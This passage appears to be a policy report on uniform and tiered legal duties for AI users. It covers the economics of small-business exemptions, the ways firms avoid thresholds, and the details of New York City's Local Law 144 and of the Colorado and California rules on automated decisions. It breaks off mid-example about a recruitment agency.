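# Uniform and tiered legal duties for AI users, and how each is avoided

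## How uniform and tiered duties work, and what each gives people a reason to do

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whom each rule binds. One option is a uniform duty, or scale-invariant duty, which is a legal duty that applies to every use of a given kind, whatever the size of the user or the model. For example, a law might require any employer that screens job applicants with software to test that software for bias. The requirement would be the same for a shop with two vacancies as for a company that hires thousands.

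Unlike a uniform duty, a tiered duty applies, or grows heavier, only above a stated line. For example, a company might have to publish a safety plan only if it has trained a very large model, or only if it earns more than a certain sum in a year. A duty's trigger is the quantity or fact that decides whether the duty applies, and its threshold is the value of the trigger at which the duty begins.

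Laws used thresholds long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, gives two American examples. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties, to spare small firms the burden. The Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, because their failure would do the most damage.

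### Who has to comply

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or a recruitment agency. A developer builds the model or system and puts it on the market; European Union (EU) law calls this party a provider. Companies between the two modify a finished model, often by training it further on their own data. The choice of trigger largely determines which of these parties has legal duties.

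| Trigger | Whom it usually binds | When that party can know |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use, such as hiring or lending | Deployers, sometimes also developers | When it plans the use |
| Training compute | Developers | Before training |
| Capability, as tests measure it | Developers | After training |
| Number of users | Platforms and developers | After release |
| Revenue | Developers or deployers, depending on the law | From its accounts |
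| Staff | Employers, and so mostly deployers | From its payroll |

Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has been the most common trigger in rules written specifically for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that tying scrutiny to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so it serves as a stand-in for those capabilities. A compute trigger also tends to spare small developers, since an organisation that can pay for an enormous training run can usually pay for compliance too.

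A duty of this kind affects users only indirectly. A hospital that subscribes to a large model has trained nothing, so the law binds the model's developer, and the hospital sees the effects in the price, the contract or the documentation. How the duty applies to those who modify a model is less clear. Their additional training may use a tiny fraction of the original computing power, which puts them far below the threshold if the law counts only what they added and far above it if the law counts everything that went into the model. Bommasani and colleagues consider addressing such derivative models essential to making duties proportionate.

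### Why the same duty weighs more on a small user

Part of the cost of obeying a rule grows with how much a firm uses AI. The rest is fixed compliance cost, which does not depend on the firm's size or how much it uses AI. It includes reading the law, working out whether it applies, writing a policy and training staff. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, treats total cost as a fixed amount plus an amount that varies with size, so the fixed cost per unit of size falls as a firm grows. One of his examples is a jewellery company with 90 employees whose vice-president told the US Congress that it had spent $4,000 revising its application form and job descriptions to comply with disability law. That work costs the same however many people a firm hires.

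Large firms can also save on variable compliance costs, because they have enough compliance work to employ a specialist, while in a small firm the owner does it. Small firms can narrow the gap by buying compliance from a contractor that spreads its fixed costs over many clients. Bradford's example is the standardised pension plan. A software vendor that tests a hiring tool once for all its customers would spread its costs in much the same way.

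*Regulation and small business*, a literature survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, found that rules imposing the same requirements on everyone burden small firms more, relative to their size. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks. That share peaked at around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Both findings can be true, because American rules already exempt many small firms, and inspectors may visit them less. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists tiered rules and uneven enforcement, along with fixed costs, as factors behind the pattern. Because the American figures come from a system full of exemptions, they are of little use for estimating what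 a uniform duty would cost its smallest users.

### An invented example

Suppose a law requires firms to check the output of a certain AI tool. The checks prevent $3 of harm per use and cost each firm $20,000 a year plus $1 per use. The duty is worth imposing on a firm only if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, which happens above 20,000/(3 − 1) = 10,000 uses a year.

Under a uniform duty, a firm with 1,000 uses pays $21,000, or $21 per use, to prevent $3,000 of harm. A firm with 16,000 uses pays $36,000, or $2.25 per use, to prevent $48,000 of harm. The duty produces a net loss of $18,000 at the first firm and a net gain of $12,000 at the second, so the lawmaker applies it only to firms with more than 10,000 uses.

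The larger firm now has a reason to split in two. Each half would have 8,000 uses and owe nothing, so the firm would save $36,000, and $48,000 of harm would go unprevented. The firm would be willing to pay lawyers almost $36,000 to arrange the split. Under the uniform duty, splitting would have raised its bill from $36,000 to $56,000, because each half would have paid its own $20,000.

### Four ways out

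Splitting means dividing one activity among several entities, accounts or transactions so that each stays below a threshold. Bank customers do it when they break up a cash deposit that would trigger a report. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds up related entities or transactions before comparing them with the threshold. In the example, two halves with one owner would count as a single firm with 16,000 uses. How well the rule works depends on how it defines "related" and how much the regulator knows about who owns what.

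A firm can also avoid the duty by staying below the threshold. An all-or-nothing threshold encourages this because the 10,001st use brings a compliance bill of $30,001. Suppose each use earns the firm $5 before compliance costs. A firm that stops at 10,000 uses makes $50,000. To make the same amount while complying, it would need 17,500 uses, because 17,500 × (5 − 1) − 20,000 = 50,000. Every firm that would otherwise have between 10,000 and 17,500 uses earns more by cutting back to 10,000. This leads to bunching, an unusual number of firms or products just below a threshold with a gap just above it, as economists have found among French firms near a staff threshold.

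A uniform duty applies to users of every size, so a firm that wants to avoid it has a reason to look at the law's wording. Definitional exit means avoiding a duty by arranging or describing a use so that it falls outside the law's definition. Bradford (2004), in a second article on exemptions, points out that a rule for "all green objects" implicitly exempts objects of every other colour. If a law covers software that makes a decision, a firm can have an employee approve each recommendation and describe the software as advice. This may not improve protection, but it removes the duty and the whole cost of complying, whatever the firm's size. Tiered duties also rely on definitions, of revenue or of a model, and firms can try to fall outside those in the same way.

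Ignoring the duty and saying nothing costs a firm even less. Where each firm judges for itself whether a rule covers it, an outsider cannot easily tell an exempt firm from one that is breaking the law. In the example, if a regulator checks one firm in fifty, the fine would have to exceed $1.05 million for the threat of it alone to make the firm with 1,000 uses spend $21,000 on compliance. Staying silent is illegal for a firm the rule covers, but a uniform duty gives small users a strong reason to do it.

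The remaining way to avoid a duty is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the place, legal form or product design that carries the lighter duty. Firms can do this under both uniform and tiered laws. The main limits are how far the law reaches across borders and how much the move costs.

### When an exemption is worth having

Economists call it "tiering" when smaller firms face lighter requirements. Brock and Evans showed in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) that when compliance costs large firms less per unit, tiered rules can sometimes be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning some people gain and nobody loses. Bradford later derived the break-even formula behind the example above, which exempts a firm if its size is below the fixed cost divided by the difference between benefit and variable cost per unit. He argued that some exemption is justified even if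 costs and benefits don't rise in proportion to size, and even if, as his opponent Richard Pierce maintained, small firms do a disproportionate share of the harm. His reason was that a firm of almost no size still incurs the fixed cost but can do almost no damage.

That conclusion holds only if exemptions are free, and Bradford did not think they were. Officials have to draft the exemption and enforce it alongside the rule, every firm has to find out whether it qualifies, and some firms will spend money to qualify. A group should therefore be exempt only if the cost of regulating it exceeds the benefit by more than the cost of the exemption itself. If the exemption costs $4,000 for each exempt firm in the example, the right threshold falls from 10,000 uses to 8,000. If it costs more than $20,000 per firm, there should be no exemption.

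Lawmakers can make the jump in duties smaller by using several tiers, each adding a requirement. This weakens the reason to stay just below any one threshold, but each tier brings its own fixed cost and there are more thresholds to enforce. Bradford also notes that a small firm's cheapest response to a duty may be to merge. He imagines five firms, for each of which compliance would cost 100 and produce a benefit of 90. If they combined, compliance would cost 350 in total and produce a benefit of 450, so if the merger costs 50, it is better to regulate them and let them merge. An exemption would instead preserve five firms that are too small to comply efficiently.

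Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, makes the case for exemptions even less certain. Brock and Evans assumed that the government can observe each firm's type, but in Kaplow's model it observes only how much each firm produces. Firms differ in efficiency, compliance has a fixed and a variable cost, and regulated output still does some harm, though less per unit than exempt output. With an exemption, the most efficient firms typically produce above the exemption threshold and comply, a middle group produces exactly at the threshold, and the least efficient stay below it. Some in the middle group have cut their output to qualify for the exemption. Others would have produced less, or nothing, without an exemption, and their extra output is the more harmful kind. The best policy can therefore be to have no exemption, however expensive compliance is, and higher compliance costs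 do not necessarily justify a more generous exemption.

Kaplow's more surprising result is that firms may have too little reason to drop below the line, as well as too much. The firm with 17,500 uses earns $50,000 after any compliance costs whether it complies or cuts back to 10,000 uses, so its choice changes only the harm to others. If an unchecked use does $4 of harm and a checked one $1, cutting back raises total harm from $17,500 to $40,000. If the figures are $8 and $5, cutting back lowers total harm from $87,500 to $80,000, because 7,500 uses no longer take place. Bunching is therefore not always a failure of the law. Splitting doesn't offer this benefit, because all the uses continue without the checks.

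Australia's Productivity Commission, in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, found that tiering is more likely to help where small and large firms serve different customers. Hairdressers are an example, because their clients will not readily switch to a distant chain. Where small and large firms are close rivals, an exemption shifts business towards the exempt firms. A threshold is also easy to set wrongly. In the study's calculation for payroll tax in New South Wales, changing the assumed return on public spending by 1.26 percentage points was enough to move the best exemption from a payroll of 600,000 Australian dollars to 500,000.

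### What makes a good threshold

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold should depend on the law's purpose. A threshold based on staff or revenue may suit lawmakers who want to protect start-ups, while those worried about misuse of a dangerous capability should look at test results for that capability. Firms should also be able to learn early enough that a duty applies, people should agree on how to measure the quantity used, and someone outside the firm should be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that few complied with earlier New York policy that let the regulated party alone decide whether it was in scope.

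Every trigger for stricter duties has weaknesses. Staff numbers are easy to count, but they can exclude a small company that builds an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and include a huge manufacturer that is experimenting with AI. Capability is closest to what lawmakers fear, but the tests come late and experts disagree about which to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a specialised system can be dangerous in its own field despite poor scores on general tests. The number of users reflects a model's reach, but the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people use it.

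Training compute can be estimated early, and the methods for measuring it are fairly settled. But it does not reflect how people use the model, which limits its value as a guide to risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing compute thresholds do not cover inference, the computing done when a model runs, although extra computing then can make a model more capable. Data-centre operators can see how much computing their customers use, so outsiders could in principle check developers' figures. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on what developers report themselves. Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and they want regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

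## New York City's hiring law: one duty for every employer

New York City's Local Law 144 is close to the simplest form of a uniform duty. Employers may not screen applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year, and the same rule applies to a corner shop and a bank. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

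The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using an unaudited tool, and it sets no minimum number of staff, vacancies or applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), limits the law by location to jobs at a New York office, fully remote jobs that belong to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the law has "broad applicability to individuals and businesses". The vendor that built a tool has no duties under the law, although most employers that use such tools lease them from a vendor.

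### What an employer has to do

Before using a tool, an employer needs a bias audit less than a year old, from an auditor who has no job with the employer or the vendor and no financial interest in either. The calculations are simple. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which fills in the details of the law, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then works out an impact ratio for each group:

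impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is their rate divided by the white rate, or 0.84. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit need not cover age or disability.

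Local Law 144 does not define a failing result. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law does not adopt it. The department tells employers that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer must then publish a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and all the rates and ratios. It has to stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about it and which qualifications it assesses. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have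 to offer one.

In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health asked the city to exempt health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and feared that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. The final rule contains no such exemption, but an employer can avoid a separate wait for each vacancy. It can put a general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for every later vacancy.

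### What a small employer pays

Most of these costs are fixed, since an auditor runs the same calculations for 200 applicants as for 200,000. Little public evidence shows what small employers pay, but the rule lets them share one audit, which their vendor can commission using data from many customers.

An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data. Once it has used the tool, it can do so only if it gives the auditor its own records. The department does not let employers use software to infer applicants' race or sex, so an employer's records are useful only if applicants supplied that information. If there is too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data and explain why. The employer remains legally responsible even if the vendor arranged everything.

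A small employer that commissions an audit of its own data is also more likely to have to publish an alarming ratio that arose by chance. The department's rule gives the example of an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 12 Asian women, 25% score above the median, compared with 75% of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. One more high score among the Asian women would raise it to 0.44. Some groups in the example have only four members, so a single person changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but four people are 2.4% of 168, so that exception does not cover them.

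### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, provided that this output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council left that phrase undefined. Under the department's rule, a tool meets the test if the employer does any one of the following:

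- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose two employers lease the same tool and combine its score with ratings for experience and a work sample. Employer A gives the score 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each. The law applies because the score has more weight than any other criterion. Employer B gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so the law does not apply and Employer B owes no audit, summary or notice.

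The tool's score can still determine who gets the job at both firms. Suppose one applicant has a tool score of 90 and two ratings of 60, and another has a tool score of 50 and two ratings of 70. The first applicant outscores the second by 72 to 62 at Employer A and by 69 to 64 at Employer B, despite the lower ratings.

Because the test compares the score with the next heaviest criterion, the tool's absolute weight matters surprisingly little:

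| Weight of the tool's score | Other criteria | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Two at 30% each | Yes |
| 30% | Two at 35% each | No |
| 50% | One at 50% | No |
| 11% | Nine at about 9.9% each | Yes |

As the rule is worded, Employer A could even escape it through definitional exit without changing a single decision. If it merged its two 30% criteria into one "overall assessment" worth 60%, every applicant would get the same total as before, but the tool's 40% would no longer be the largest share.

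This way of avoiding the law has a practical limit. The law covers screening at every stage, so an employer that rejects everyone below a certain score before considering anything else is relying solely on the tool at that stage. To stay outside the law, Employer B has to rate every applicant on the other criteria too. That is easy with 50 applicants and close to impossible with NYU Langone's 368,536, unless the employer can rate them on the other criteria directly from the application form. Unlike most of the cost of complying, the cost of avoiding the law this way can rise with the number of applicants.

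Employers can also avoid the law in other ways. The rule covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their importance, so it does not cover a formula whose weights a manager set by hand. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use the same software to search a bank of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply, without having the software audited or notifying those people. Colorado and California have since written their own definitions of a covered decision.

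### What investigators found

Few employers published audit results at first. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report for a legal trade publication, found results from five companies in September 2023, two months after enforcement began.

In a later, more systematic search, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

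It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study cannot show that. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the three-part test, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided, so a missing audit may be lawful. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The term describes what the public can know about an employer, and they stress that it does not mean non-compliance. They give seven possible explanations for a missing document, some of them more innocent than others:

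| Explanation | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Yes |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is right |
| It sent the notice by email or post | Yes, though it must still publish the audit |
| It put the documents where few people would find them | Doubtful, because the rule requires clear and conspicuous posting |
| It has never heard of the law | No |
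| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and is withholding it to reduce legal risk | No |

The compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If all of them did, the 18 reports would mean that 5% had published an audit as the law requires. If only 98 did, the rate would be 18%, and if only the 18 that published reports did, it would be 100%. Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure for how many employers use these tools, although surveys suggested that use was widespread and growing. A very high compliance rate therefore seems unlikely, but the actual rate is unknown.

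Nearly all the audits that employers published showed impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair, since vendors have long aimed to meet this rule. Or employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law didn't apply to them. Published audits alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they are a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general.

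Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. Earlier searches found far fewer, but they covered different periods and different employers, so the higher count doesn't mean that compliance rose. Gerchick and colleagues also report extensive difficulty finding the audits, archiving them and extracting information from them. The city keeps no central register, and each employer posts its own summary.

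### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested whether a complaint would get through. They called the city's 311 line to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Mayuga had told the council six months earlier that the department had not received a significant number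 of complaints. Because so many calls were misrouted, the low number is weak evidence of how many employers were complying. Applicants also have trouble complaining about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

The auditors then rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had taken the companies' names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so they had made some visible effort to comply. The review does not show how common violations were among employers that had published nothing, which are the ones most likely to have ignored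 the law.

Part of the problem was a lack of resources. Mayuga said her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law. But the auditors also found that it had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have helped. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no authority to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

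The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. An employer that does not disclose its tool therefore remains hard to catch, even if the department keeps all its promises.

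The department's capacity has grown since then. Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), he reported that the department had 409 staff in May and authority to employ 561, the highest number in its history. He planned to use the first new posts to implement major new laws. He listed many recent cases, including ones involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

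Levine has since focused more on AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that his strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The following month, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, described a new research and analytics division and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The council has also passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

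### Whether it pays to publish

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, a year of unlawful use costs $547,500, which Wright and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. The City of New York's penalty schedule starts lower, at $375 for the first violation and $1,350 for the second, so a full year would cost $546,225 for an employer that answers the charges. The true maximum may be higher, because each failure to give a required notice is also a separate violation. The law firm Fisher Phillips reads the law as having no cap.

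Suppose that complying costs $20,000 a year and that an employer that doesn't comply risks a fine of $547,500. Complying saves money on average if the chance of the fine is above 3.7%, or about one in 27. If publishing an audit also raises the chance of a $5 million discrimination case by two percentage points, the expected cost of complying rises by $100,000, and the chance of the fine would have to exceed 22%. These figures are invented, but even 3.7% seems high for a department that found one problem in 32 companies and does not search for employers that publish nothing.

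Employers have some reason to fear a lawsuit. A low impact ratio on a company's own website gives rejected applicants and regulators evidence that they would normally get only after someone complained. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to employers that publish audits under a local law. They argue that this gives employers a strong incentive to remain deliberately ignorant, since an employer that never commissions an audit has no bad result to disclose.

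This may not explain most of the silence. An employer can be sued whether or not it has published an audit, and a ratio above 0.8 is of limited use to a plaintiff. The federal risk may also be shrinking. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against disparate impact, which can make a hiring practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. But state and city laws against discrimination still apply in New York, so a weaker federal rule would not make publication safe.

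The fines are uniform too, so a penalty of $547,500 that could close a small business would have little effect on a bank. A small employer therefore risks more if it is caught breaking the law, but its audit also costs more per applicant and is more likely to produce a bad ratio by chance. For a firm with only a few vacancies a year, the simplest option may be to stop using the software.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid these tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Avoiding the tools is lawful and removes any bias that came from the software. Whether applicants are better off depends on the people who read their applications instead, and no law requires employers to audit those people or publish their selection rates.

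## Colorado and California on automated decisions: with and without a small-business exemption

Colorado and California have written broader rules on automated decisions than New York City's hiring law, covering areas such as lending, housing, education and health care as well as hiring. Colorado's first law exempted small deployers from some duties. The state later replaced it with a law that places lighter duties on deployers of every size. California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law already covers, so many small firms have no duties under them.

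### Colorado's exemption for fewer than 50 staff

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about someone, or were a substantial factor in one. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. They also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and describe on their website which systems they used and how they managed the risks.

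A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could skip the programme, the assessment and the website statement. To keep the exemption, it had to meet these conditions for as long as it used the system:

- it did not train the system on its own data
- it used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed
- if the system went on learning, it learned from other people's data
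- it passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied

These conditions kept the developer's assessment relevant, because the small firm was using more or less the system the developer had assessed. They also made the exemption easy to lose. A three-person recruitment agency that trained its tool on its own past placements would have owed the full set of duties.

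Exempt deployers still had to take reasonable care and tell people about the system before using it on them. After an adverse decision, they had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The exemption therefore removed much of the fixed compliance cost but kept the duties whose cost grows with the number of decisions.

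Staff numbers were a rough guide to how much AI a firm used. An agency with 40 employees could rank 50,000 applicants a year and be exempt, but a bakery with 60 employees that ranked 30 was not. Hiring a fiftieth full-time employee brought three new duties at once, so a firm near the threshold had a reason to use contractors instead. A firm with 90 employees could have split into two companies of 45 to qualify, because the exemption did not count affiliated companies' employees together.

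No one found out whether firms in Colorado would do this. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and, as Workforce Bulletin reports, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Two bills in the Colorado General Assembly that would have narrowed the law were not enacted. One would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and also those with less than $5 million in revenue. The other would have broadened the staff exemption and relieved deployers of some duties when they used AI only for recruitment.

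### Lighter duties for everyone

Colorado enacted the replacement, SB 26-189, in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that senators introduced it on 1 May 2026 and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and contains no exemption based on staff size or revenue. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or a ranking, that people use in deciding something about an individual.

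A deployer must give notice before it uses such a tool in a consequential decision. A prominent public notice close to where the decision begins is enough, so the deployer doesn't have to contact each person. An employer, for example, could put a link beside its application form.

After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to request more detail, including the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The new text omits the 2024 law's requirement to give the principal reasons for the decision.

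The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data. This right covers facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so a rejected applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not the score. The person can also ask for human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. Deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A small firm could argue that less review is reasonable for it, which might informally restore a size exemption.

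Deployers must also keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision.

| Duty | 2024 law, ordinary deployer | 2024 law, exempt small deployer | 2026 law, every deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No, but pass on the developer's | No |
| Website statement about systems | Yes | No | No |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No, though other discrimination laws apply |
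| Notice before the decision | Yes, directly if possible | Yes, directly if possible | Yes, and a public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes, with the main reasons | Yes, with the main reasons | Yes, with the tool's role |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Three-year records | Of impact assessments | No | Of compliance in general |

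Small deployers lost their exemption, but most of their duties other than record-keeping became lighter. The legislature freed all deployers from the three duties that the exemption had covered, so larger deployers gained the most.

Bradford's break-even formula helps explain why an exemption now matters less. Suppose the 2024 duties prevented $30 of harm per decision and cost a firm $20,000 a year plus $10 per decision. It would be worth exempting firms that make fewer than 20,000/(30 − 10) = 1,000 decisions a year. If lighter duties cut the fixed cost to $2,000, the break-even point falls to 100 decisions. Even if they prevent only half as much harm, it is 2,000/(15 − 10) = 400. These figures are invented, but lower fixed costs weaken the case for an exemption unless the rule also becomes much less useful.

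The new duties do not depend on an organisation's size, but they do vary by sector. The law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms. Most of the law does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal law already requires if those contain the necessary information.

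### California's limits on who is covered

California's privacy agency adopted its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, as part of a package that also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* gives January 2026 as the package's effective date, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. They must tell people before using ADMT for a significant decision, let them opt out in certain contexts, and explain on request how they used it.

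The rules bind only businesses under the California Consumer Privacy Act. A business qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- annual revenue above about $28 million, the figure in the state's cost estimates
- buying, selling or sharing personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year
- earning more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data

California's revenue threshold does not exempt every small business, because a small company that trades in data can still be covered. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, a cost form from August 2025, counts 52,326 covered businesses. Of these, 24,667 meet the revenue threshold and the other 27,659 qualify through their data. The agency estimates that between 6,915 and 27,659 of the covered businesses are small. The upper figure equals the number that qualify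 through data alone, so the agency apparently counted all of those as small in its upper estimate.

### How a deployer could avoid each law

In both states, AI users can avoid the duties by keeping their tools outside the legal definition of what is covered, but the definitions differ. Colorado covers a tool if it "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, and excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

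In Colorado, a tool's score can count even if every other criterion has more weight, so the easiest way to avoid New York's law does not work there.

A Colorado deployer could instead replace the ranking with a summary. The law excludes tools that only organise or present information for a person to review, provided they produce no score, classification or other inference that materially influences the decision. This exclusion would probably cover a tool that listed each applicant's qualifications, but not one that labelled some applicants "strong match". A summary can still favour an applicant by leaving things out, which an outsider would struggle to detect. The attorney general may adopt presumptions and examples to clarify what "materially influence" means.

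California's definition is much narrower. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, sets out, the rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
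- have the authority to make or change the decision

A business that meets all three conditions has no ADMT under the rules, so it has none of the related duties. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes this as a way to use such tools while avoiding "burdensome compliance activities". Arguing that a tool is not AI would not help, because the definition does not mention AI. One commenter worried that companies would instead call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules cover any technology that meets the definition.

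Human review therefore removes the duty in California, whereas in Colorado it is part of the duty. California's approach may protect people better than New York's weighting test, because a business can escape the rules only by putting a qualified person in charge of the decision. How much this helps depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer approves 99% of the tool's recommendations, the decisions alone would not show whether they checked every file carefully or barely opened them.

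Genuine review also takes time. At five minutes per applicant, a business with 2,000 applicants a year would need about 167 hours. One with 200,000 would need almost 16,700 hours, or more than eight full-time employees. The largest users would therefore need the most staff time to avoid California's rules this way, even though scale is not part of the definition.

### One recruitment agency under three rules

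Suppose a recruitment agency has 40 employees and $5 million in revenue. It receives 2,000 applications a year for 100 jobs and ranks the applicants with a tool it bought. Recruiters look at both the ranking and the applications before choosing, and they reject 1,900 people.

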